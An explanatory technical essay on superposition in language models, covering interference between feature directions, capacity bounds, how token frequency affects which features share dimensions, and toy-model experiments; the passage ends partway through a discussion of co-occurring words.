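# Superposition and shared feature directions in language models: interference, token frequency and the order in which tokens are learned

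## Tokens, directions and interference: the background

In neural networks, superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this word is French", and the network represents it as a direction in the space of its internal values. When features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, an effect researchers call interference.

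A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Language models are an obvious place to look for superposition because their vocabularies have far more tokens than their vectors have dimensions. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives the example of a small model with 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions. At most 768 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so the tokens have to share directions.

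Tokens such as the comma and "the" occur in nearly every paragraph of English, while most of the vocabulary is rare. Do frequent tokens get directions with less interference than the rest, and does a model learn them first? Both questions are easy to confuse, partly because "sharing" can refer to three different things inside a model.

### One token's path through a model

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. When the token "the" appears in a text, its vector, called its embedding row, becomes the first hidden state at that position. Each layer then computes an update from the hidden state and adds it back in. Attention layers carry information between positions, and the MLP layers between them transform each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda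 and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream.

A second table, the unembedding matrix, comes after the last layer. It also has one vector per token, called the token's readout row. The dot product of the final hidden state with a token's readout row gives that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. At the position of "the", these are the probabilities of each token coming next.

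The two tables do different jobs, and a stripped-down case makes this plain. With no layers at all, the embedding row goes straight to the readout rows, and the best such a model can do is to approximate how often each token follows each other token. "Barack" then needs an embedding row that gives a high score with the readout row of "Obama", and nothing requires it to match the readout row of "Barack". When Elhage and colleagues looked for the main directions of variation in both tables together, they found some dimensions that both tables used and others that only one of them used. (Some models do use a single table for both jobs, and then the distinction between embedding rows and readout rows disappears.)

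Directions can be shared in three places. At the input, two tokens' embedding rows can overlap, so a layer that detects one token also responds somewhat to the other. At the output, two readout rows can overlap, so a hidden state that raises one token's logit also moves the other's. In between, features can overlap inside the hidden state, which holds much more than the identity of the current token. The hidden state is severely crowded. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions. Overlap measured in one of these places is weak evidence about the other two. For example, two readout rows might lie close together only because their tokens fit the same contexts.

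### Features, directions and what a readout picks up

"Feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three: any function of the input, any property a human would understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They prefer the third but concede that it is slightly circular. Defining features is less of a problem for tokens, because anyone can check whether the current token is a comma.

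Write fᵢ for the value of feature i (zero when the feature is absent) and wᵢ for its feature direction. The hidden state is then

h = Σᵢ fᵢ wᵢ

The linear representation hypothesis is that trained networks approximately have this form. A fair amount of evidence supports it. One argument for it is that most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, so a later neuron can pick up a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

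To read feature i back, take the dot product of h with wᵢ:

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = fᵢ‖wᵢ‖² + Σⱼ fⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, with the sum over every j other than i

If wᵢ has length 1, the first term is the feature's own value. The sum is the interference. A term in the sum is zero when the two directions are at right angles or when feature j is off, so overlap causes interference only when the overlapping feature is active.

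Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a later layer need not read a feature along its own direction wᵢ. It can read along another direction vᵢ, and interference then depends on the overlap between vᵢ and wⱼ. This matters for anyone who measures angles between feature directions, because two directions can overlap a good deal while a well-chosen readout still separates the features.

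Overlap also isn't enough for superposition. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, set two conditions on a set of features. Every feature must overlap with at least one other in the set, and a single decoder (any procedure that takes h and returns estimates of the feature values) must recover each value to within a stated error. They measure the error as the share of a feature's variance that the decoder leaves unexplained. The second condition excludes sets of vectors from which no decoder can recover the values. A set with fewer features than dimensions could meet both conditions, so superposition in the usual sense also requires more recoverable features than dimensions.

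Prieto and colleagues show that interference can help. When two words tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do, and their directions overlap, the presence of one supports the reading of the other. Their experiment left common function words and prepositions out of the vocabulary, so it gives no direct evidence about "the" or "of".

### Three features in a plane

The smallest interesting case has three directions of length 1 in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to each other. The dot product of any two is −0.5. Each readout then goes through a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

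| Features on, each at value 1 | Hidden state | Three readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| first only | w₁ | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | w₁ + w₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, recovery is perfect. Shi and colleagues note that this holds at any strength of the feature, so two dimensions can carry three features as long as only one is on at a time. When two are on, each lowers the other's readout to 0.5. When all three are on at equal strength, the hidden state is the same as when none are on.

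*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) names the two kinds of interference. *Alternating interference* occurs when one feature is on and causes a false reading for another that is off, as with the −0.5s in the first row. *Simultaneous interference* occurs when both features are on and each distorts the other's value, as in the second row.

Alternating interference is the easier kind to remove. Here it is negative, so the ReLU removes it without changing the true reading. If two of the directions were 60 degrees apart, the false reading would be +0.5 and would pass through the ReLU. Subtracting 0.5 from every readout before the ReLU would remove it, but would also reduce the true reading from 1 to 0.5.

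Interference is harder to correct when several features are active at once. After the ReLU, a reading of 0.5 for the first feature could mean that the feature is on at half strength by itself, or at full strength alongside the second. A better decoder can tell these cases apart. It subtracts the smallest of the three raw readouts from each of them and multiplies the results by two thirds, which correctly gives 1, 1, 0 for the second row. No decoder can recover the third row, because the hidden state no longer contains the information.

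How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. Suppose two independent features are each on 1% of the time. Exactly one is on in about 2% of cases and both are on in 0.01%, a ratio of roughly 200 to 1. If each is on 20% of the time, exactly one is on in 32% of cases and both are on in 4%, a ratio of 8 to 1. Gurnee and colleagues make the general point that the benefit of representing a feature and the chance of alternating interference both grow in proportion to the feature's probability p, while the chance of simultaneous interference grows with p². Rare features can therefore share a direction with little simultaneous interference, while frequent ones seem poorly suited to sharing.

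The argument for giving "the" and the comma directions of their own assumes that features are independent, but token identities are not. Only one token can stand at a given position, so "this token is a comma" and "this token is 'the'" are never on together, however common each may be. Gurnee and colleagues make the same observation about n-grams (runs of n tokens) and call them an extreme case, in which simultaneous interference can never occur. Interference is still possible for features that attention layers bring in from elsewhere in the text, such as "a comma came shortly before", since these can be on together with almost any other feature.

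### Why a polysemantic neuron proves little

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations, taken just after a function like the ReLU has acted on each coordinate separately. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In language models, few neurons seem to have a short, clean description. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to describe GPT-2's 307,000 neurons automatically. GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them.

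Superposition would explain why some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must serve several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two features lie along the axes of two neurons, so that each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the first feature lies along (0.71, 0.71) and the second along (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. There is still no superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions and their directions are still at right angles, so each feature can be read out exactly.

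Gurnee and colleagues looked for evidence of superposition in neurons that detect compound words such as "social security". The neurons they found also fired on many unrelated phrases, but the summed activation of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in their data. To address the rotation problem, they compared individual neurons with random directions in the same space and found that the neurons predicted the compound words better. The neuron axes are therefore meaningful, and one would expect features to line up with them if there were enough neurons for every feature. They argue that there are more features than neurons because a model handles so many names and phrases. I find this argument persuasive, but they did not count the features.

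The coordinates of a hidden state have no special status, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and leave the model's output essentially unchanged. To study sharing in hidden states, one therefore needs the feature directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a small artificial network, the feature directions are parameters that researchers can look up, but in a trained language model they are unknown. Researchers most often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations. A standard SAE multiplies a hidden state by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which produces a list of values usually much longer than the hidden state. It then rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of learned directions, each weighted by one of these values. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt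 state and also penalises (or caps) the number of values active at once. Ideally, each learned direction approximates a feature direction and its value approximates fᵢ. Researchers then examine the text on which a recovered feature is most active to judge its purity, the degree to which it responds to a single token or concept.

Shi and colleagues report that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score well while splitting one of the model's features into several. They also cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An SAE's features are estimates of the model's features, and a good score doesn't show that the model uses them.

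### Frequent tokens, structural tokens and checkpoints

Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency in a large body of text is roughly proportional to 1/r^α, where r is the word's rank from most to least common and α is close to 1. If α equals 1, the word at rank 1,000 occurs a thousandth as often as the word at rank 1. George Kingsley Zipf described the pattern in the 1930s, though *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces it to a 1916 publication by Estoup. *Frequency-Ordered Tokenization for Better Text Compression* (2026) reports that the ten most common words make up over 20% of all word occurrences in enwik8, a standard sample of English Wikipedia.

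Language models process tokens rather than words, and Zipf's law holds only approximately for tokens. *Length-MAX Tokenizer for Language Models* (2025) reports an exponent of 1.08 for byte-pair encoding, a widely used method that builds a vocabulary by merging frequent pairs of symbols. But *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (2025) finds that the curve often breaks into segments with different slopes, and *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) limits its analysis to part of the ranks. "Zipfian" is best taken to mean very skewed, with a long tail.

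The most frequent tokens include many function words, which are grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "and". They also include some structural tokens, such as punctuation, spacing, brackets and line breaks, which organise text more than they carry content. Studies often merge the two groups. For example, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) uses a list of "function tokens" made up of three articles, ten prepositions and six punctuation marks. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) describes determiners, prepositions and punctuation as the elements usually thought to carry the least meaning. Because many frequent tokens are also structural, effects of frequency and of grammatical role will often appear on the same tokens, which makes results harder to explain. Rarer structural tokens, such as an unusual bracket, help to tell the two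 effects apart.

A model also gets far more practice on frequent tokens, so it may learn them sooner. Testing this requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at successive steps of training. Two public model series provide them, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. Gurnee and colleagues used seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and suggested following individual neurons through the checkpoints.

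Researchers can run the same text through each checkpoint and record a token's surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of one half gives a surprisal of 1 bit, and one in 1,024 gives 10 bits. They can also compare the weights and hidden states directly. Either way, if something is missing at one checkpoint and present at the next, they know only that the model acquired it somewhere in between.

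## Theory: how many features fit, and which get room of their own

A model with 768 dimensions cannot keep the vectors for 50,000 tokens all at right angles to one another, but it can keep them close to right angles, up to an exact limit.

### The least possible overlap

Let n be the number of features and m the number of dimensions, and give every feature direction length 1, so that the dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. The Welch bound, which L. R. Welch published in 1974, puts a floor under the largest overlap. However one arranges the directions, some pair must satisfy

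|⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| ≥ √( (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) )

For 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions, this is √(49,232 / 38,399,232), or about 0.036. At least one pair of directions must therefore be at least 2 degrees away from perpendicular.

Shi and colleagues sketch the proof. The dot products form an n × n table whose diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to n. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, because the vectors have only m coordinates. If m numbers sum to n, their squares sum to at least n²/m. The squared entries of the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, so they also sum to at least n²/m. The diagonal contributes n, so the squared overlaps sum to at least n(n − m)/m. Dividing by the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries shows that the average squared overlap is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), and the largest can't be smaller than the average.

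So the typical (root-mean-square) overlap also cannot be lower than 0.036. Random directions come very close to this minimum, with a typical overlap of 1/√768, or about 0.036. But 50,000 random directions form 1.25 billion pairs, and the closest pair would have a cosine of roughly 0.22.

### Small overlaps add up

At a cosine of 0.036, one other active feature adds a harmless amount of interference to a reading, but the interference from many active features can add up. If 28 other features are on at strength 1 and their contributions all have the same sign, they add about 1 to the reading, so a feature that is off gives about the same reading as one that is fully on.

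The signs usually differ, so the contributions partly cancel and their total grows with the square root of the number of active features. With random signs, the total is typically about 0.19 for 28 features and reaches 1 at about 780.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) starts from the simplest worst-case guarantee. If at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and no two feature directions have an absolute cosine above μ, then no reading is off by more than kμ. For 50,000 features in 768 dimensions, this would guarantee errors below one half with up to 13 active features if every cosine were exactly at the Welch floor, but with only two if the directions were random. Guaranteeing errors below 0.1 with ten active features requires every cosine to be under 0.01, and by the Welch bound, 50,000 features would then need at least 8,300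 dimensions.

### Feature capacity

The Welch bound concerns the whole set of directions. To describe how much room one feature has, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define its capacity as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

The sum runs over every j, including i itself. If wᵢ is at right angles to all the other directions, only the term for i is left and the capacity is 1. Overlap with other directions makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller. Two features that point in opposite directions along one line have a capacity of 1/2 each. Three features at 120 degrees in a plane have 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3 each. (A feature with no direction at all gets 0 by convention.)

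In both examples the capacities sum to the number of dimensions, and they can never sum to more. To see why, take row i of the table of dot products and divide it by its own length, which gives a vector uᵢ of length 1. The square of the i-th entry of uᵢ is exactly Cᵢ. All the rows lie in one subspace with at most m dimensions, since the table has rank at most m. A vector of length 1 in that subspace can't have an i-th entry larger than the shadow that the i-th coordinate axis casts on the subspace. The squared lengths of all n shadows add up to the dimension of the subspace, so

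Σᵢ Cᵢ ≤ m

If 50,000 tokens share 768 dimensions equally, each gets about 0.0154 of a dimension. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the m dimensions can be divided in any other way, as long as each feature gets between 0 and 1. Giving 100 tokens a full dimension each would reduce the share of the other 49,900 only from 0.0154 to 0.0134.

Capacity describes how feature directions are arranged, and a feature with low capacity can still be readable. Garg and colleagues show this by adding the same long vector to a set of nearly perpendicular directions. Any two of the resulting feature directions can have a cosine of 0.9, which reduces their capacities to almost zero. A later layer can still read every feature accurately by using readout directions that are nearly perpendicular to the added vector. This is no longer possible if the feature and readout vectors must all have length close to 1,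 because each readout direction then has to line up with its own feature's direction, and different features have to be nearly perpendicular. Scherlis and colleagues also offer a second definition of capacity, which first stretches the space until the feature directions spread evenly over it. Under that definition, a shared component uses up about one dimension and has little other effect on capacity.

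### The count depends on the decoder

How many features fit also depends on how a later layer reads them. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Let each feature be 0 or 1, independently on with probability p, and let the hidden state be h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that returns ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second is right when neither is on and when exactly one is on. It fails only when both are on, because h is then 0 and both look absent. The share of each feature's variance that it explains is

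R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

which approaches 1 as the features become rare.

If the decoder can only multiply h by a number and add a constant, it can explain at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. This is because each feature contributes half of the variance of h. For n uncorrelated features of equal variance in m dimensions, a linear decoder can explain at most m/n of the variance on average, which is 1.5% for 50,000 features in 768 dimensions.

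An active feature can still be identified reliably when the explained variance is this low. Suppose one feature is on at a time and the directions are random. The active feature reads 1 and every other feature reads between about -0.22 and 0.22, so a cutoff at 0.5 identifies the active feature every time. The explained variance is tiny because any given feature is nearly always off, and its many small false readings together outweigh the rare true one. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a low score from a linear probe (a linear decoder trained to detect a feature) doesn't show that the feature is missing.

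Garg and colleagues therefore require every reading to be within a fixed error ε, rather than measuring explained variance. This must hold for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. They let the designer choose the feature and readout directions freely. For linear readouts, a width of order k² log n / ε² is enough, and random directions achieve it. They also show that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) · log(n/k) at fixed ε, so one can't do much better.

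The lower bound is harder to prove because the readout directions need not match the feature directions. The proof starts from Noga Alon's theorem that a table with 1s on the diagonal and small entries everywhere else must have high rank. The table of overlaps between readouts and features has rank at most m, so if m is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that some readout picks up at least 2k other features by more than ε/k each. At least k of those contributions have the same sign, so when those k features are active together, the reading is off by more than ε.

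A decoder that searches for the feature values needs less width than a linear readout. Basis pursuit looks for the values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed hidden state. It recovers all k-sparse inputs exactly at a width of order k log(n/k). With ten times as many active features, the width has to grow about a hundredfold for linear readouts but only about tenfold for basis pursuit. Basis pursuit's guarantee requires that no small group of feature directions comes close to cancelling out. The three directions at 120 degrees fail this condition because they sum to zero. Random directions satisfy it with high probability, but we cannot assume that a trained model's directions do.

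An actual layer computes linear readouts followed by something like a ReLU, which clearly helps when two features share one dimension. But Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't change how the required width grows with k, if the layer must distinguish on from off for every allowed input. Frequency matters because a trained network only needs to do well on average over the text it sees, so combinations that almost never occur add almost nothing to its loss.

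### Frequency: p against p²

Take the two features in one dimension again. One option is to give the whole dimension to the first feature and report the second as always off. The squared error is then 1 whenever the second feature is on, or p on average. The other option is to store both in opposite directions. Each feature then has an error of 1 when both are on, which happens with probability p², so the total is 2p². Representing the second feature gains p and costs 2p², and sharing wins whenever p is below one half. (If the first option is allowed to guess the dropped feature's average instead of zero, sharing with the ReLU decoder wins below one third.)

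The last row of the table extends the comparison to the full-sized case, assuming 50,000 independent features with evenly spread directions in 768 dimensions. It gives the typical size of the fluctuations that the other features add to a single reading.

| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from representing the second feature, p | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Cost when the two coincide, 2p² | 0.005 | 0.00000002 |
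| Cost as a share of the gain, 2p | 10% | 0.02% |
| Variance explained by the ReLU decoder | 94.7% | 99.99% |
| Features on at once, out of 50,000 | 2,500 | 5 |
| Typical fluctuation in a reading whose true value is 0 or 1 | 1.7 | 0.08 |

The fluctuations are larger than the signal when features are active 5% of the time, but at 0.01% a cutoff removes nearly all of the fluctuations.

Frequent features also cause more interference when they share a line with another feature. Suppose a rare feature with probability 0.0001 shares a line with one that is on 5% of the time. The expected error from interference is 2 × 0.05 × 0.0001, which is 10% of the error that representing the rare feature removes. If both features are equally rare, that share falls to 0.02%. A network that minimises its error should therefore pack rare features together and keep frequent ones apart, and the toy networks of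 Elhage and colleagues do give a feature more space when it is on more often.

The argument depends on a decoder that removes alternating interference, the false readings of features that are off. With a linear decoder, an active feature disturbs its neighbour's reading whether or not the neighbour is on. The harm from this interference then grows with p, as the gain does, so rarity is no longer an advantage. Elhage and colleagues find that representing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile in the linear version of their toy model.

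### How a network should divide its capacity

Scherlis and colleagues treat this trade-off as a problem of dividing the network's m dimensions among features. At the optimum, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't lower the loss, so a little extra capacity must lower the loss equally for every feature with a fractional share. Features for which extra capacity would lower the loss by more than this, even when they already have a full dimension, get exactly 1. Features for which it would lower the loss by less, even when they have no capacity yet, get 0.

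They solve the problem exactly for a network whose target is a weighted sum of squared features, where the weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The result depends on their kurtosis κ, the average fourth power of a feature's value, which is high when the feature is nearly always zero and occasionally large. If κ is at most 3, as for a bell curve, the m most important features get a dimension each and the network drops the rest. Above 3, the capacities are

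Cᵢ = (κ − 1)/(κ − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(κ − 3), cut off at 0 and 1

where λ is set so that the capacities sum to m. Features share dimensions when their importance lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ. For features that are uniformly distributed around zero whenever they are on, κ is 1.8/p. At p = 0.05 the sharing range spans a factor of 17.5 in importance, and at p = 0.0001 a factor of about 9,000. Rarity thus widens the range of features that are worth keeping at a fraction of a dimension.

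This model gives every feature the same frequency, so it doesn't directly predict what happens to frequent tokens. A rough substitute is to set importance proportional to frequency. With 50,000 very sparse features in 768 dimensions and frequencies proportional to 1/rank, the formula gives about the 107 most frequent features a full dimension each. The feature at rank 1,000 gets about 0.1 of a dimension, and the one at rank 50,000 gets about 0.002. In English text, the top 107 would include the comma, the full stop and most of the common function words.

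It's a tempting prediction, but it relies on treating tokens as independent features.

### Tokens exclude one another

Each position holds only one token, so the p² term is zero for every pair of token identities. If we consider only simultaneous interference, a comma with p = 0.05 can share a direction as safely as a rare surname can.

Token identities also need few dimensions. Sixteen binary digits have 65,536 combinations, enough to number every token in the vocabulary. A model can give each token a direction in 16 dimensions, with each coordinate set to +1/4 or −1/4 by the matching binary digit of the token's number. The dot product of the current token's direction with itself is 1, and with any other token's direction it is at most 0.875, because at least one coordinate differs. Subtracting 0.875, applying a ReLU and multiplying by 8 gives 1 for the right token and 0 for all the others.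 This method uses 16 of the 768 dimensions and treats "the" the same as the rarest token.

Packing tokens that tightly would be risky in a real model, because the margin is only 0.125 and the hidden state soon contains much besides the current token. Spreading the tokens over more dimensions makes the readings more robust, and frequency has some influence on which tokens get the extra distance. If a comma causes a small false reading of a neighbouring token, it does so every time it appears. Errors left over from alternating interference therefore still count in proportion to p, which is some reason to keep very common tokens away from the others. This reason is weaker than it is for independent features, because a suitable bias can remove this kind of error completely.

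Elhage and colleagues tested something close to this case by training toy networks on sets of features in which at most one member could be on at a time. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the networks placed the members of each pair in opposite directions and the two pairs at right angles to each other. Features that always came on together took perpendicular directions when there was room. The experiment supports the role of exclusivity, but a pair is much smaller than a vocabulary of 50,000, and the members of each set were equally common, so it did not test frequency.

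Inside a language model, exclusivity holds for the current token but not for features that attention layers bring in from elsewhere in the text, so the p² argument applies in full again to those features. At the output, only one token will come next, but the model has to spread its probability over several candidates, so "a comma is likely here" and "'and' is likely here" are often true at once.

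In Gurnee and colleagues' summary of the toy-model results, the most prevalent and important features get dedicated dimensions, while those in the long tail are increasingly superposed. This applies only partly to tokens, because theory predicts cleaner directions for features that are both frequent and often active alongside others, and more sharing among features that are rare or exclude one another. A common token's identity is frequent but excludes every other token. "The" and the comma should therefore have at most a modest advantage among the embedding rows, and the features that later layers build from them should have a larger one.

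## Experiments with small networks

The theory describes the best arrangement of feature directions, but a network in training starts from random weights and may learn a worse one. To find out which arrangement training produces, researchers choose the features in the data and train networks small enough to inspect.

### Five features in two dimensions

Most of this work descends from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Earlier papers had speculated about superposition, and mathematicians had long studied a related problem called compressed sensing, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration in a neural network. Theirs has to squeeze n feature values into m numbers and then rebuild them:

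h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the feature direction wᵢ. The network uses the same matrix in both steps, so it reads each feature along its own direction. The data are synthetic. Each feature value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ stands for how much a feature would help a real model to predict. In most of the experiments all features are on equally often, so only importance tells them apart.

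In the best-known experiment, a small network is trained to represent five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When every feature is always on, the network puts the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is on 20% of the time, it keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 10%, it keeps all five, arranged in a pentagon.

Unlike opposite pairs, the pentagon produces interference that the ReLU alone won't remove. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of +0.31, so each feature causes a positive false reading of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.45 combined with vectors of length 1.20 would remove these false readings and still give an output of 1 for a feature at full strength, but the output for a feature at half strength would be only 0.28. The trained networks have a slight negative bias and slightly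 longer vectors, which is a compromise between these two errors.

With 20 features in five dimensions, each 0.7 times as important as the one before, the less important features are the first to share dimensions as features become rarer. Over a middle range of rarity, the most important features still have their own dimensions. Once features are rare enough, all of them share.

Why does the ReLU matter so much? For a linear network, Elhage and colleagues derive a loss with two parts:

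Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩², with the second sum over all i ≠ j

The first part of the loss rewards representing a feature and the second penalises overlap. With two equally important features in one dimension, dropping one gives a loss of 1. Storing both in opposite directions also gives a loss of at least 1, because shorter vectors reduce the overlap but weaken the features. If only one feature is on at a time, adding a ReLU removes the negative overlap, and the loss from storing both falls to zero.

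### Abrupt switches, and one feature made rarer

The best arrangement of features can change suddenly as their importance or frequency changes gradually. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's importance relative to the first from 0.1 to 10 and the frequency of both features from always on down to 1%. The networks either left out the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp borders between the three outcomes.

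Adding importance to the earlier comparison, in which two features are each on with probability p, explains the borders. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, the loss is p when the first is dropped, Ip when the second is dropped, and (1 + I)p² when they share a direction. At p = 30%, sharing is best when I is between 0.43 and 2.3. At p = 5%, it is best when I is between 0.05 and 19. Sharing can therefore be best even when one feature is many times as important as the other, if both are rare.

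The most direct test of frequency in the paper starts with five equally important features arranged in a pentagon, each on 5% of the time, and changes how often one of them is on. The other four move away from that feature as it becomes more frequent and toward it as it becomes rarer. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement leaves it out and puts the other four in two opposite pairs.

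Gradient descent often got stuck in a worse arrangement than these, so the researchers had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. They add that this problem is much worse in two dimensions than even in three. Still, a language model is usually trained only once, so some of its overlaps may be due to chance in that run.

In a larger experiment with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, features tended to get 3/4 of a dimension in a tetrahedron, 2/3 in a triangle, 1/2 in an opposite pair and 2/5 in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained similar networks in which each feature was active only 0.1% of the time, and found no clean shapes, only an upper limit on the overlaps. Most words are rarer than that, so these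 shapes probably don't describe a vocabulary well.

### Frequencies that fall with rank

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the same kind of network but made the data more like language. They removed the importance weights and made the i-th most common feature occur with a probability proportional to 1/i^α. A frequent feature then matters more only because errors on it come up more often, which is closer to how a language model's training treats tokens. By default, each sample has one feature on, on average. With 1,000 features and α = 1, the most common feature is on in 13% of samples and the rarest in 0.013%.

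Adjusting weight decay also controls superposition, without any change to the data. Weight decay is a standard part of training that shrinks all weights a little at every step. With enough of it, the vectors of rare features shrink to nearly zero, and the network keeps roughly as many features as it has dimensions. Reversing its sign produces the opposite effect, called weight growth, which pulls every feature vector towards length 1. The network then represents all the features with overlapping directions.

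| | Weak superposition (weight decay) | Strong superposition (weight growth) |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent features | length near 1, little overlap | length slightly above 1, small overlaps |
| Rare features | length near 0 | length slightly below 1, larger overlaps |
| Main source of error | features left out | interference |
| Effect of width m on the loss | depends on the frequencies | roughly 1/m over a wide range of frequencies |

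In the weak regime, the loss is close to 4/3 (the mean square of an active feature's strength) times the total frequency of the dropped features. Suppose a network with m dimensions keeps exactly the m most frequent of 1,000 features, with α = 1. Widening it from 50 to 100 dimensions reduces the loss by only 23%, from 0.53 to 0.41, because the frequency distribution has a long tail. When α is above 1 and there are many more features than dimensions, the same reasoning gives a loss proportional to 1/m^(α−1), which the trained networks roughly followed.

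The strong regime behaves differently because the network represents every feature. When feature j is on, it adds an error of about ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ to the reading of every other feature i. The squared error is therefore roughly proportional to the squared overlap. By the Welch bound, the average squared overlap of many well-spread vectors is about 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width roughly halves the squared error. Liu and colleagues argue that the ReLU and the bias change the size of the loss but not this dependence on width.

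About m²/2 features were longer than 1, or all of them if there were fewer than that. This is close to m(m + 1)/2, the largest number of directions that can all have the same minimal overlap. The mean squared overlap of these features was also close to the Welch floor, while the remaining features overlapped more. If frequencies fall steeply enough, these poorly placed remaining features dominate the error and the loss follows 1/m^(2(α−1)) instead. Liu and colleagues observed that the switch comes at α of about 1.5, but they did not derive this.

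Under weak superposition, a very common feature nearly gets a dimension of its own. Under strong superposition, it belongs to a large group of features that are spaced slightly better than the rest. At a width of 39, that group would have about 760 members, so they could average at most 0.05 of a dimension each. A few features could still have much more than the average. If five of the 760 had a whole dimension each and the others spread evenly over the remaining dimensions, the group's mean squared overlap would rise by only about 14%, which is easy to miss on a plot covering many widths.

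The well-spaced group also grows quickly with width. For 768 dimensions, m²/2 is about 295,000, far more than the 50,000 tokens of the running example. If tokens were a model's only features and it behaved like the strong-regime toy, nearly all of them would be in the well-spaced group and frequency would make little difference. Liu and colleagues place language models in the strong regime, but those models reach it without weight growth. The reason is unknown, though Liu and colleagues suggest that training through a softmax may be responsible. The toy experiments can't settle this because they use squared error.

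### When overlap helps

Both toy models mostly treat features as independent, but words tend to occur together. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, the network gave features that were always active together similar directions when it had too few dimensions to put them at right angles. When the features were also frequent, the network kept only the sum of each pair and lost the difference between the two.

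Prieto and colleagues replaced the synthetic features with real word statistics in their bag-of-words (BOWS) experiments. Each sample records which of 10,000 words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia. They trained the same kind of ReLU network on 1.6 million samples.

The way overlap can help is easiest to see in a linear network. The best one projects the data onto its m main directions of variation. If the data lie entirely within those directions, the interference in the reading of feature i is exactly

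(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ

If a word's own vector supplies 30% of its reading, the words that occur with it supply the other 70%. The vectors can then be short, and their squared lengths add up to m, say 200. Storing every word at full length and filtering the interference with a ReLU needs a total close to the number of words, 10,000. Narrow layers and weight decay therefore both favour short vectors that rely on co-occurring words.

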